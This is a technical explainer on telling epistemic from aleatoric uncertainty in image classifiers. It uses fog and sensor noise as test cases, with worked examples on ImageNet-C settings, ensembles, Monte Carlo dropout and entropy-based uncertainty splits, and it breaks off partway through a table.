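# Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty under image corruption, with fog and sensor noise as test cases

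## What are the two kinds of uncertainty, and what should fog and noise do to them?

Uncertainty estimation is the branch of machine learning that studies how much to trust a model's answer. In computer vision, researchers usually divide this uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more or better training data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty remains for a given kind of input no matter how good the training is. Many methods now produce a separate score for each, and one common way to check these scores is to corrupt an image in a known way and see which score changes. Researchers usually expect fog to raise the epistemic score and random sensor noise to raise the aleatoric one.

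Suppose a car steers by cameras alone, and its perception model was trained only on pictures of roads in clear weather. In fog, the vehicle ahead becomes a pale grey patch. A person might still recognise it, but the model has had no examples of cars seen through fog, so its output could be almost anything, including a confident "open road". NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, raised its inquiry into Tesla's camera-only driving software to an engineering analysis (EA26002) in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). According to that document, the software in the crashes reviewed so far failed to detect the poor visibility or alerted the driver only immediately before impact.

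The same car now drives on a clear but very dark night. Little light reaches the sensor, and random speckle covers the picture. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), gives the everyday example of a phone photograph taken in low light, where some pixels are wrong. A dark upright shape a few pixels wide stands at the roadside, either a pedestrian or a post. Even if the model has learned from thousands of night images like this one, that does not help much, because the speckle has swamped the few pixels that would distinguish the two.

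### The terms

A prediction is the model's answer for an input, such as "pedestrian" for one region of the image. Most classifiers assign a probability to every possible answer. Confidence here means the probability of the top answer, although Valdenegro-Toro uses the word for any number that grows with the likelihood of a correct answer. A model that gives "pedestrian" 0.7, "post" 0.2 and "tree" 0.1 predicts "pedestrian" with confidence 0.7. A model can have a confidence of 0.5 in fog or in the dark, and we can't tell from that number what caused the uncertainty.

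Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Someone who knows no Swahili and has to guess whether "kichwa" means head or tail would put the odds at fifty-fifty, just like someone betting on the toss. A dictionary would remove the uncertainty about the word, but nothing comparable would remove the uncertainty about the coin.

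The same source also gives a more exact version of the distinction. Let *x* be an image and *y* its correct label. Even someone who knew the true probabilities *p*(*y* | *x*) would often be unsure which *y* is correct, and that remaining uncertainty is aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty is the gap between the actual model and the best possible predictor, and it has two parts. The chosen type of model may be unable to represent the right rule, or the training data may be too few or too poor to pick out the best model of that type. The Lamarr Institute's *Uncertainty estimation* (2022) illustrates epistemic uncertainty on the road with a pedestrian in a lion costume at carnival time, who is perfectly visible but unlike anything in the training set. The dark shape at the roadside is an example of aleatoric uncertainty.

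Swapping labels is a fairly clean way to add aleatoric uncertainty. *Position* (2026) swapped up to half of the cat and dog labels in the training set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. As the share of swapped labels grew, accuracy fell and the average aleatoric score rose, while the epistemic score stayed roughly constant. Fog and sensor noise are less clean ways to add aleatoric uncertainty because they change the image and leave the label alone.

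Such a change is called a corruption. For example, a photograph of a truck with artificial fog laid over it is still a photograph of a truck. The benchmark CIFAR-10-C applies a range of corruptions to CIFAR-10 images. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) lists nineteen of them, including fog, Gaussian noise, snow, several kinds of blur and JPEG compression. Gaussian noise adds a random amount, drawn from a bell curve, to each pixel, and is a simple stand-in for real sensor noise.

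Covariate shift is the broader notion that the images a model receives in use differ from its training images, while the rule linking images to labels stays the same. A driving model trained on images from Californian summers and used in a Norwegian winter faces covariate shift, because the roads look different but a lorry should still be labelled a lorry.

An uncertainty estimator is any method that attaches one or more uncertainty scores to a prediction. The easiest kind to picture is the ensemble, a group of models that engineers train separately on the same task. Say there are five, and each has to choose between "car" and "road" for the grey patch in the fog. Three give "car" a probability of 0.95 and two give "road" 0.95. Their disagreement serves as the epistemic score. For the dark shape at the roadside, all five might instead return about 0.5 for "pedestrian" and 0.5 for "post".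 There is no disagreement here, yet every member is individually undecided, and this shared indecision feeds the aleatoric score. (The formulas come later.)

A toy example in *I Find Your Lack of Uncertainty in Computer Vision Disturbing* (2021) shows both effects on a single curve. The ensemble's output variance followed the noise in the training data within the range of that data and grew sharply outside it. A conventional model on the same task made errors outside the range with no sign that it was extrapolating.

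### The expected responses

Fog should make the members of an ensemble disagree because no labelled image constrained their answers on foggy scenes. Training pushes each member towards the correct labels on the training images, so they give similar answers on clear roads. But each member applies the rule it learned to fog as well, and rules that agree on clear images can give different answers on foggy ones.

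If sensor noise wipes out the detail that distinguishes two classes, the same pixels are compatible with both, and the best available prediction spreads probability over the two. Models that have learned this will all give much the same spread.

Confidence should fall in both cases. In the fog example above, the five models' average probability for "car" is 0.59, although each model is 95% sure of its own answer. In the dark, the average is about 0.5 for either label. The drop in confidence shows that something is wrong, and the epistemic and aleatoric scores should show which kind of uncertainty is responsible.

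| Corruption | Epistemic score | Aleatoric score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, absent from training | rises | stays about level | falls |
| Gaussian sensor noise | stays about level | rises | falls |

The table describes what researchers call disentanglement, in which each score responds only to its own source of uncertainty.

Much of this expectation goes back to Kendall and Gal's *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017). They gave sensor noise as an example of aleatoric uncertainty and argued that unfamiliar situations raise only epistemic uncertainty. They trained networks to estimate depth from single images, using a quarter, a half or all of the Make3D dataset. As the data grew, the epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while the aleatoric variance stayed between 0.48 and 0.53. When they gave the network trained on all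 of Make3D indoor scenes from a different dataset, the epistemic variance rose to 4.87 and the aleatoric variance fell slightly to 0.46.

Their segmentation results, where the network labels every pixel, fit the claim less well. When a network trained on road scenes was tested on indoor ones, its epistemic score rose nearly ninefold, but its aleatoric score also more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264. So the separation was only partial, even in the founding experiment. Switching from road scenes to indoor ones is also a much larger change than adding fog to a street, and Kendall and Gal tested neither fog nor added noise.

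*An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty* (Ancell, Bennett and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the noise row with a small experiment. It used 10,000 generated greyscale images of 40 by 40 pixels. Half showed a spot of light on a noisy background and half only the noise, and the network had to estimate the strength of the spot. The network's weights were random variables, so repeated runs on one image gave slightly different answers, much as the members of an ensemble do. Empty images and images with a faint spot got high aleatoric scores, because a weak signal is hard to tell from a chance pattern in the noise. The empty images, which made up half of the training set, got low epistemic scores.

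That is the pattern in the table, but it depends on the network having been trained on images with this noise, which the table doesn't mention. The same team also added noise of a kind absent from the training set as one way to create unfamiliar images for the epistemic score to flag.

### What the table takes for granted

Fog and noise can each bring both kinds of uncertainty, so matching each corruption to a single kind is an assumption. Thick fog can add aleatoric uncertainty by hiding a distant car completely, which no amount of foggy training data would undo. Noise can add epistemic uncertainty, because it can be as new to a model as fog is. Papers also disagree on the labels. *Position* treats Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 as covariate shift. *UECP* (2026), on cars that share their sensor data, lists "environmental variability" with sensor noise among the aleatoric sources. *MUAD* (Franchi,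 Yu and colleagues, 2022), which presents a synthetic driving dataset, classes unseen weather as aleatoric, the reverse of the fog row. Real conditions also occur together. The settings of one scenario in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) combine rain, fog and a sun below the horizon.

The table also assumes that each score measures the quantity it is named after. This is difficult to check because, as Franchi and colleagues stress, there is no ground truth for uncertainty. An annotator can mark where a pedestrian is, but not how much epistemic uncertainty an image ought to produce. Corruption tests are attractive because they supply an expected direction where no true value exists. But they can only test the two assumptions together. If noise raises the epistemic score, the estimator may be faulty or the noise may have been unfamiliar to the model,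 and the result alone cannot distinguish these.

A model with too little information makes systematic errors. *Why machine learning models fail to fully capture epistemic uncertainty* (2025) explains how an estimator can attribute those errors to measurement noise, which makes the aleatoric score too high. The paper illustrates this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a curve with a margin of error. In that example, uncertainty caused by the model's lack of information was attributed to noise in the data. A similar misattribution in fog would raise the aleatoric score for a reason unrelated to the limits of the image.

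An aleatoric score can also stay flat under corruption even when the estimator is working properly. *GEM-FI* (2026), which tested an estimator on corrupted images, notes that mild corruption may leave plenty of evidence for the correct class, so the model stays confident and the score need not rise. A flat score is therefore weak evidence against an estimator under light noise, but stronger evidence once the noise is strong enough to make the model err.

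### Why the difference matters for action

Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of uncertainty may not matter to a system that has to act immediately on its best guess. A car about to hit something should brake whether the shape is unfamiliar or blurred. The distinction is useful when the system can decline or postpone a decision, or when someone can gather more information.

A high epistemic score in fog means the model is working outside the conditions it learned, so the sensible response on the road is to slow down and hand over control while there is still time. Kendall and Gal make this their main argument for epistemic scores in safety-critical systems. For developers, the response is to collect foggy training data. *FogDrive* (2026) is a dataset built for this use. It contains about 660 simulated driving scenes, or some 133,000 frames, with each scene in a clear version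 and three foggy ones with visibility of roughly 165, 100 and 50 metres. The geometry and annotations are identical in all four versions, so engineers can train on the fog and also measure how much it harms performance.

The epistemic score can also guide which images to collect. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) makes this point about active learning, where the model's scores determine which images people label next. Labelling regions of high epistemic uncertainty should improve the model, while concentrating on regions of high aleatoric uncertainty would be inefficient. Once a model has learned what grainy night images look like, training it on another hundred thousand of them will not make the shape at the roadside any less ambiguous.

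When the aleatoric score is high, a different input can help, such as a more sensitive camera, a thermal sensor, or another look from closer up. Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a given kind of input. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when the learner has one measurement of each object and separate completely when it has two. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* notes that richer inputs take more data to learn from, so epistemic uncertainty may go up. This could happen when a car gets a new thermal camera, because its model has had little training on thermal images.

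Papers can differ in how they classify uncertainty that another view would reduce. *Uncertainty-Aware Gaussian Map for Vision-Language Navigation* (2026), which studies agents that follow route instructions given in words, classes uncertainty as epistemic if more views could reduce it, and lists sensor noise as aleatoric. Under the definitions used here, a second view is a new input, and it can resolve uncertainty that was aleatoric in the first.

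Mistaking either kind of uncertainty for the other would cause problems on the road. A car that treated every grainy frame as unfamiliar would keep handing control back to its driver at night, often over a shape that the next few frames would have made clear. If it treated fog as noise, it would wait for a better frame when the next ones would be foggy too, and at 100 km/h it would travel almost 28 metres each second.

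## What do fog and sensor noise remove from an image, and could a better model recover it?

Fog and sensor noise damage an image in different ways, and how much of the damage a better model could undo depends on what each does to the light. In an invented example, a classifier has to tell dark objects from bright ones from a single brightness reading per object, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Dark objects have a true brightness of 0.25 and bright objects 0.75, so the contrast between them is 0.5. Both kinds are equally common.

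### Fog

Fog droplets scatter part of an object's light away before it reaches the camera. They also scatter daylight into the camera's line of sight, and meteorologists call this extra light airlight. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, use the standard optical model, which combines the two effects at each pixel:

*I* = *Jt* + *A*(1 − *t*), where *t* = exp(−*βz*)

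*J* is the pixel's brightness in clear air and *I* its brightness in fog. *A* is the brightness of the fog, which any object fades to if it is far enough away. The transmission *t* is the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera. It decays exponentially with the distance *z*, in metres, at a rate set by the attenuation coefficient *β*, which is larger in thicker fog. Each metre of fog therefore removes the same proportion of the remaining light.

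Values of *β* are hard to picture, so researchers often quote the visibility *V* instead. By a convention dating back to Koschmieder's 1924 work, *V* is the distance at which a black object against the horizon keeps 2% of its contrast. Solving exp(−*βV*) = 0.02 gives *V* = 3.912/*β*.

Suppose the visibility is 100 m and the object is 50 m away. Then *β* is about 0.039 per metre, *βz* is 1.956 and *t* is about 0.14. The airlight adds the same amount to a dark object as to a bright one, so it doesn't change the difference between them. Multiplying by *t* shrinks the contrast of 0.5 to 0.07.

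Two papers that report a visibility of 100 m can describe fogs of different density, because visibility depends on the contrast threshold used to define it. The World Meteorological Organization's *Measurement of Visibility* uses a 5% threshold for its official measure, which makes the visibility about 3/*β*, where *β* is the fog's extinction coefficient. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) follows the same convention and defines fog as anything that cuts visibility below 1 km. At a visibility of 100 m, an object 50 m away keeps 22% of its contrast under the 5% threshold, compared with 14% under a 2% threshold.

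The formula also assumes uniform fog and illumination along the line of sight. Patchy fog and headlights at night both break that assumption. Lee and Shang (2016), in *Visibility*, argue that Koschmieder's link between *β* and visibility works only when an ordinary object can be seen from tens of kilometres away. If they are right, a figure such as "100 m" is better read as a label for a value of *β* than as a prediction of how far a driver would see.

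### Sensor noise

Gaussian noise has a simpler formula. *ConwayNet* (2026), which tests image classifiers under the standard noise corruptions, writes it as

*x̃* = clip(*x* + *ε*), with *ε* drawn from a bell curve of mean 0 and standard deviation *σ*

Here *x* is the true value of one pixel in one colour channel and *x̃* is the noisy value. The standard deviation *σ* sets the typical size of the error. Clipping turns values below 0 into 0 and values above 1 into 1, and the program then rounds them to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file. Each pixel gets an independent draw, and *σ* is the same in dark and bright areas. With *σ* = 0.08, about two-thirds of the readings from a dark object in the example fall between 0.17 and 0.33.

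In a real camera the noise depends on the brightness. Light arrives as separate photons, and the number that hit a pixel varies at random even when the scene is perfectly still. A pixel that expects 100 photons is typically off by 10, or 10%, and one that expects 10,000 is typically off by 100, or 1%. Because this photon noise comes from light itself, a perfect sensor would have it too, as *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* (2020) points out. The camera's electronics then add read noise, which is present even in complete darkness. *Reconstructing the Noise Manifold for Image Denoising* (2020) puts the two into one formula:

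variance = *r* + *sy*

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. Here *y* is the true brightness, *r* is the contribution of read noise and *s* sets the strength of photon noise. Both *r* and *s* change with the camera and its ISO setting. *SNIC* (2025), a work on synthesising realistic noise, describes this kind of model as an improvement on plain Gaussian noise because it includes the noise that grows with the signal.

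The type of noise slightly affects where the classifier should divide dark from bright. The best threshold is halfway, at 0.5, under plain Gaussian noise. It drops to about 0.46 under pure photon noise, because readings from bright objects spread more widely than those from dark ones. A model trained only on Gaussian noise would set the threshold slightly too high, and training on real noise would correct this.

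Dim light adds a larger correctable error. Mohammadi, Honari and colleagues (2026), in *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind*, explain that a camera subtracts a "black level", the reading its sensor gives with no light, and that the recorded value can be slightly wrong. In dark scenes, processing may amplify the picture a hundredfold or more, which turns a tiny error in the black level into a visible colour shift. Because of this error, the noise no longer averages to zero. Mohammadi and colleagues trained a network to estimate the offset from the noisy image and remove it, so a model can learn to undo at least this part of real sensor noise.

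### How ImageNet-C makes its fog and noise

Many experiments take their fog and noise from ImageNet-C. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced this dataset, which applies 15 corruptions to test photographs from ImageNet, a large object-recognition dataset. Each corruption has five severity levels, from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong). The paper also introduced CIFAR-10-C, made in the same way. The settings below come from the code library yamle, which adapts the original program. The last column assumes the photograph contains at least one fully white pixel.

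| Severity | Noise *σ*, ImageNet-C | Noise *σ*, CIFAR-10-C | Fog strength *c*, ImageNet-C | Contrast left by that fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 1.5 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 2.0 | 33% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 2.5 | 29% |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 2.5 | 29% |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 3.0 | 25% |

The strongest noise in CIFAR-10-C is weaker than severity 2 in ImageNet-C, so a severity number means little without the name of the benchmark. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026), a study of a driving model, treats a *σ* of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale (0.04 on the scale used here) as typical camera sensor noise and a *σ* of 70 (0.27) as severe low light. ImageNet-C noise therefore starts at about twice the typical level and ends well above the severe one.

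Hendrycks and Dietterich note that Gaussian noise can appear in low light, but their program adds the noise without darkening the image. Their benchmark includes photon noise as a separate corruption called "shot noise". Kar and colleagues' low-light corruption simulates a dark street more closely because it darkens the image, then adds both photon and read noise.

For fog, the ImageNet-C program draws a random cloud pattern by subdividing a grid again and again and adding smaller random offsets at each step. The pattern *F* has a value between 0 and 1 at every pixel and is different for each image. The program adds *c* times *F* to the picture and then scales the sum down. If *m* is the brightest value in the original picture, the result is

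*I* = *m*(*J* + *cF*)/(*m* + *c*)

If we write *t* for *m*/(*m* + *c*), this becomes *I* = *Jt* + *mF*(1 − *t*), apart from a final clipping step. This is the fog formula with a patchy random airlight *mF* in place of *A* and a single transmission for the whole image, which doesn't depend on the distance *z*. In real fog with a visibility of 100 m, a pedestrian 5 m away keeps 82% of their contrast and a tower 500 m away keeps practically none, whereas in ImageNet-C both keep the same share.

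Kar and colleagues made a fog corruption that thickens with distance, using a second network to estimate the distances in ordinary photographs. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, did the same for a range of visibilities and estimated that ImageNet-C's five fog severities are equivalent to visibilities of only 110 m down to 55 m.

Synthetic fog added to a finished photograph can be too easy to remove, even when it accounts for distance in the scene. It reduces the photograph's existing noise along with the contrast, so the ratio between them hardly changes. Outdoors, fog weakens the light before it reaches the sensor, which then adds its noise at full strength.

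Treibitz and Schechner, in *Recovery Limits in Pointwise Degradation*, simulated a hazy scene without noise in which the distant parts looked blank, and stretching the contrast brought the objects back. When they added slight noise, the same stretching amplified the noise too, and small distant details stayed lost. They also point out that airlight adds photon noise of its own, which remains after software subtracts the airlight's average brightness.

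ImageNet-C's fog therefore mostly tests what a model has learned. At severity 5, the contrast of 0.5 in the example would still span about 32 of the 256 brightness levels. A model has to separate the random cloud from the scene, and rounding and light JPEG compression destroy some detail, but much of the information is still in the file.

### The classifier in fog

Suppose the classifier has learned in clear air with *σ* = 0.08, the mildest noise in ImageNet-C. The best rule is to call every reading above 0.5 bright. A mistake requires an error of more than 0.25, which is just over three standard deviations, so the classifier is wrong about 0.1% of the time. It can also work out how probable each answer is from the two bell curves it has learned:

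*p*(bright | *x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−0.5(*x* − 0.5)/*σ*²))

The first 0.5 in the exponent is the contrast and the second is the threshold. A reading of 0.5 gives a probability of one half, and a reading of 0.6 gives more than 0.999.

Now suppose the objects are 50 m away in fog with a visibility of 100 m, and *A* is 0.8, the value Fauzan and Surya use. The airlight adds 0.69 to every reading. Dark objects then read about 0.72 on average and bright ones about 0.79, both far above the threshold. The classifier calls nearly everything bright, including almost all the dark objects, so its error rate is 50%.

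The model's mean confidence in fog is 0.999, the same as in clear air, so the confidence drop (mean confidence on clean images minus mean confidence on corrupted ones) is close to zero. For a typical dark object in the fog, the formula gives odds of about 35 million to one in favour of "bright". Overconfidence, meaning mean confidence minus accuracy, rises from zero to about 0.5.

An ensemble would not reveal the problem either. If engineers trained five such classifiers on separate sets of clear images, each would put its threshold near 0.5, and all five would call the foggy object bright. They would not show the disagreement expected in fog, even though retraining shows that part of the uncertainty is epistemic.

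Retraining on foggy examples at this distance moves the classifier's threshold to 0.76, halfway between the two new averages, and reduces the error to about 33%. The error can't fall further because the remaining contrast of 0.07 is less than one standard deviation of the noise, so the two bell curves overlap heavily. Mean confidence drops to 0.67, which matches the accuracy. Of the original 50 percentage points of error, about 17 came from the model's lack of training on fog and 33 from the overlap between the curves.

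The proportions change with distance. The next table uses the same fog and noise and assumes that engineers retrain the classifier separately for each distance.

| Distance | Contrast left | Error before retraining | Error after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.34 | 9% | 2% |
| 25 m | 0.19 | 44% | 12% |
| 50 m | 0.07 | 50% | 33% |
| 100 m | 0.01 | 50% | 48% |

Too little training on foggy images causes most of the model's error at 25 m but hardly any at 100 m. A single foggy street scene contains both distances, so labelling all of its uncertainty as epistemic, or all of it as aleatoric, will be wrong for part of the image.

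These figures somewhat understate the retrained model's error. They keep *σ* at 0.08, although the airlight makes the whole image brighter. If all the noise were photon noise, with a *σ* of 0.08 at mid-grey, the irreducible error at 50 m would be about 36% instead of 33%. The figures also assume that the model is given the object's distance. Without it, a dark object at 100 m (average reading 0.789) would be almost indistinguishable from a bright one at 50 m (0.793). A distance sensor would remove that confusion.

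### The classifier in noise

Without fog, and with *σ* raised to 0.38 (severity 5 in ImageNet-C), the averages return to 0.25 and 0.75. The error of 0.25 needed to push a reading across 0.5 is now less than one standard deviation, so the classifier is wrong about 25% of the time. At severities 2, 3 and 4, its error rate would be roughly 2%, 8% and 17%. Clipping doesn't change these figures, because it never moves a reading across 0.5.

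Retraining cannot lower this 25% error. The noise spreads both classes equally, so the best threshold is still 0.5, which the classifier already uses. For a model that sees only one reading, all of the error is aleatoric.

But the classifier's confidence formula still uses the old *σ* of 0.08, which makes every reading seem far more precise than it is. Its mean confidence is about 0.98, while its accuracy is about 0.75. Retraining with the new *σ* lowers the mean confidence to match the accuracy but doesn't change the number of mistakes. For example, a reading of 0.75 now gets a probability of 0.70 for "bright" instead of nearly 1.

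Unfamiliar noise makes a model overconfident, even where its answers could not have been better. This complicates the expectation that noise raises the aleatoric score. The true aleatoric uncertainty jumps as soon as noise is added, but a score computed from the model's probabilities stays much too low until the model has learned how unreliable its inputs have become.

### More than one pixel

The example's largest simplification is that it uses a single reading. A real object covers many pixels, and averaging them cancels much of the noise, which differs randomly from one pixel to the next. If the object covers 5 by 5 pixels, the average of the 25 readings has only a fifth of the original noise. In the fog at 50 m, a retrained classifier that uses this average is wrong about 1.4% of the time instead of 33%. A classifier that keeps its threshold at 0.5 is still wrong half the time, however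 many pixels it averages. Nearly all of its error is now epistemic, only because the object covers more pixels in the same fog.

Treibitz and Schechner calculate how much averaging pixels can improve the signal-to-noise ratio. For a pattern of light and dark stripes that repeats every *p* pixels, the best square averaging window is half a period, or one stripe, wide, and it improves the ratio by a factor of 1/sin(*π*/*p*). Stripes ten pixels wide gain a factor of 6.4, and stripes one pixel wide gain nothing. Human observers have a similar limit. The WMO chapter recommends judging visibility by objects at least half a degree across, because smaller ones disappear at shorter distances. Treibitz and Schechner's limit applies to simple averaging, and a network that has learned the shape of a car could probably do somewhat better.

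With *σ* = 0.38, a classifier that averages 25 pixels makes fewer than one mistake in a thousand. A classifier trained on clear images may not have learned to average, because a single pixel was enough to be right 99.9% of the time. If it still relies on one pixel under noise, it is wrong 25% of the time, and almost all of that error is epistemic because averaging would remove it.

Something similar can happen inside a real network. Its early layers respond to small patterns such as edges and textures, and heavy noise produces false ones across the image. The later layers receive combinations of responses that never occurred in training. A network can learn to suppress these false signals, and *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) calls training on images with added Gaussian noise a powerful baseline for robustness.

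Training cannot restore information that corruption has removed entirely. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal representations, leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the object. When the corruption is milder, human performance gives a rough idea of how much information is left. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite a 2017 study by Dodge and Karam in which people coped with noise and blur better than networks did, even networks fine-tuned on such images. The information those people used was still in the pixels, so some of the networks' remaining errors were reducible.

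## How does an estimator divide its uncertainty into two parts?

In the dark-and-bright example, we could work out how much of the error retraining would remove because the example specified what fog and noise did to each reading. An uncertainty estimator doesn't have that information and has to produce an epistemic and an aleatoric score from a single image and one or more trained networks. Some estimators compare several predictions for the image, and others measure how closely the image resembles the training data.

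### The entropy split

For classifiers, the usual method starts from entropy, which measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability over the possible answers. If a model gives class *y* the probability *p*(*y*), its entropy in bits is

*H*(*p*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*)

where the sum runs over all classes. A prediction that puts everything on one class has an entropy of 0. With two classes, the maximum is 1 bit, at fifty-fifty, and a split of 0.98 to 0.02 has an entropy of 0.14 bits.

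Suppose an ensemble has *M* members and member *m* gives the probabilities *p*ₘ. The ensemble's prediction is their average, *p̄*, and the entropy of that average is the total uncertainty. The usual aleatoric score is the expected entropy, which is the average of the members' own entropies. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the reasoning: fixing one set of network weights removes any doubt about which weights are right, so the spread that remains comes from the label itself. The remainder of the total is the usual epistemic score, the mutual information:

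*H*(*p̄*) = (1/*M*) Σ *H*(*p*ₘ) + mutual information

The mutual information also measures disagreement. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p*ₘ(*y*) log₂[*p*ₘ(*y*)/*p̄*(*y*)], is a standard measure of how far one member's prediction lies from the average. It expands to −*H*(*p*ₘ) − Σ *p*ₘ(*y*) log₂ *p̄*(*y*). When we average over the members, *p*ₘ in the second term becomes *p̄*, and that term, including its minus sign, becomes the total entropy. The average divergence is therefore the total entropy minus the expected entropy, which is the mutual information. A divergence is never negative and is zero only for identical predictions, so the mutual information is zero only when all the members agree exactly.

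Two invented ensembles show the split at work. Each has three members, which give a probability for "pedestrian" when the only alternative is "post".

| | Members give 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Members give 0.98, 0.02, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Confidence | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Expected entropy (aleatoric) | 1 bit | 0.43 bits |
| Mutual information (epistemic) | 0 bits | 0.57 bits |

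Confidence and total entropy are identical in both columns, so neither can separate the two causes.

"Mutual information" refers here to what we would learn about the members from the correct label. In the right-hand ensemble, each member starts with a one-in-three chance of being the correct one. If the shape turns out to be a pedestrian, Bayes' rule changes those chances to 65%, 1% and 33%. The entropy of the choice between members drops from 1.58 bits to 1.01, a difference of 0.57 bits, as shown in the table. In the left-hand ensemble, we would learn nothing from the label about which member to trust. This fits the definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data could reduce.

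A single network has zero mutual information, so the formula counts all of its entropy as aleatoric. An engineer who had trained only the 0.98 member would see an entropy of 0.14 bits and conclude that the image was easy. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) prove in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* that this problem is general. If an ensemble has similar total entropy on two images but more mutual information on one of them, at least one member must have lower entropy on that image than on the other. A single network's entropy in fog may therefore be high or low, depending on how its training happened to turn out.

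### The variance split

When the output is a number, such as the distance to the car ahead, variance takes the place of entropy. Each member gives a best estimate *μ*ₘ and a variance *σ*ₘ² for the error it expects. The variance of the combined prediction is

total variance = average of the *σ*ₘ² + variance of the *μ*ₘ

The average of the members' variances is the aleatoric score, and the variance of their estimates is the epistemic score. Suppose three members all estimate 30 m with a variance of 36, or a standard deviation of 6 m. The estimates don't differ, so all 36 is aleatoric. If they instead estimate 24, 30 and 36 m, each with a variance of 12, the variance of the estimates is 24. The total is again 36, but two-thirds of it is epistemic.

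Nobody labels images with the correct variance, so the network has to learn it indirectly. Kendall and Gal explain how this works with a loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, of the form

(*y* − *μ*)²/(2*σ*²) + ½ log *σ*²

A larger *σ*² shrinks the penalty for an error but increases the second term. If the squared error on a certain kind of image is typically 9, the loss is lowest when *σ*² is 9, so the network learns to predict the size of its own errors. A grainy image gets a high variance if similar images produced large errors in training. The loss doesn't cover kinds of images missing from the training set, so the variance that a network trained only on clear-weather images gives in fog is an extrapolation and could be high or low.

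Kendall and Gal extended this idea to classification through the logits, the raw class scores that the softmax function converts into probabilities. Their network predicts a mean and a variance for each logit. The method then draws random logits from bell curves with those means and variances, converts each draw into probabilities and averages the results. For example, logits of 2 for "pedestrian" and 0 for "post" give "pedestrian" a probability of 0.88. If each logit has a standard deviation of 2, the averaged probability drops to about 0.73. Raising the variance can therefore reduce the network's loss on images it often misclassifies.

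With several members, Valdenegro-Toro uses the average predicted logit variance as the aleatoric part and the variance of the mean logits as the epistemic part. In his notes, he then converts each part into probabilities and takes the entropy. The resulting epistemic score can be high even when the members agree. If every member gives the same mean logit for both of two classes, the epistemic variance is zero, but the equal logits still convert to probabilities of 0.5 each, which have an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two classes. Kendall and Gal avoided this problem by reporting the epistemic logit variance itself.

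Kendall and Gal's experiments also give a reason to be careful with any method that produces only one of the two scores. Scores from networks that modelled only aleatoric uncertainty and from networks that modelled only epistemic uncertainty were about equally good at picking out unreliable pixels. Kendall and Gal suggested that a score modelled alone compensates for the missing one.

### Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

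An ensemble typically has five members, according to Valdenegro-Toro. They share an architecture and a training set, but they start from different random weights and usually receive the images in a different order, so they end with different weights but similar accuracy. The drawback is that an ensemble takes longer to train than a single network. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library and a benchmark of uncertainty methods, reports ImageNet training times of about 25 hours for an ensemble and about 3 for a single network.

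Fog raises an ensemble's mutual information if the members rely on different cues and fog damages those cues unequally. One member might detect cars mainly from their outline, another from the tail lights and a third from the shadow underneath. The members agree on a clear road, but fog can erase the shadow while the tail lights still show. Noise raises the expected entropy if the members learned from similarly noisy images.

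Monte Carlo dropout gets several predictions from one network. Dropout is a training technique that sets a random share of the network's internal signals to zero at each step, which stops the network from depending on just a few of them. Engineers normally switch it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same image through the network many times and treats each run as an ensemble member. Kendall and Gal used 50 runs and dropped 20% of the signals after each convolutional layer, while Hofman and colleagues used 100 runs and dropped half.

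The runs will disagree when the answer depends on a few weak signals, because different runs lose different ones. Fog and heavy noise can both weaken the signals, so the mechanism doesn't make the epistemic score specific to fog. All the runs also share one set of trained weights, so if training produced a rule that fails in fog, every run applies some version of that rule.

In Valdenegro-Toro's comparison on a simple curve-fitting task, the uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout stayed about the same as the training set grew, although epistemic uncertainty should have fallen. It did fall on a two-class task. With ensembles, uncertainty clearly fell on both tasks. Dropout's uncertainty may have stayed level on the curve-fitting task because the engineer chooses the dropout rate, which sets part of the spread of the predictions regardless of the data.

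### How an ensemble can miss fog and flag noise

The earlier ensemble of dark-and-bright classifiers agreed on the wrong answer in fog. With slightly different thresholds, such an ensemble can get noise wrong too. Suppose three members trained on clear images learn thresholds of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55. The outer two would be wrong about 0.3% of the time in clear air, compared with 0.1% for the best threshold, so training could plausibly produce either. The table applies the earlier confidence formula to each member.

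| Reading | Probability of "bright" from each member | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72, a dark object in fog | all above 0.99999 | 0.00 bits | 0.00 bits |
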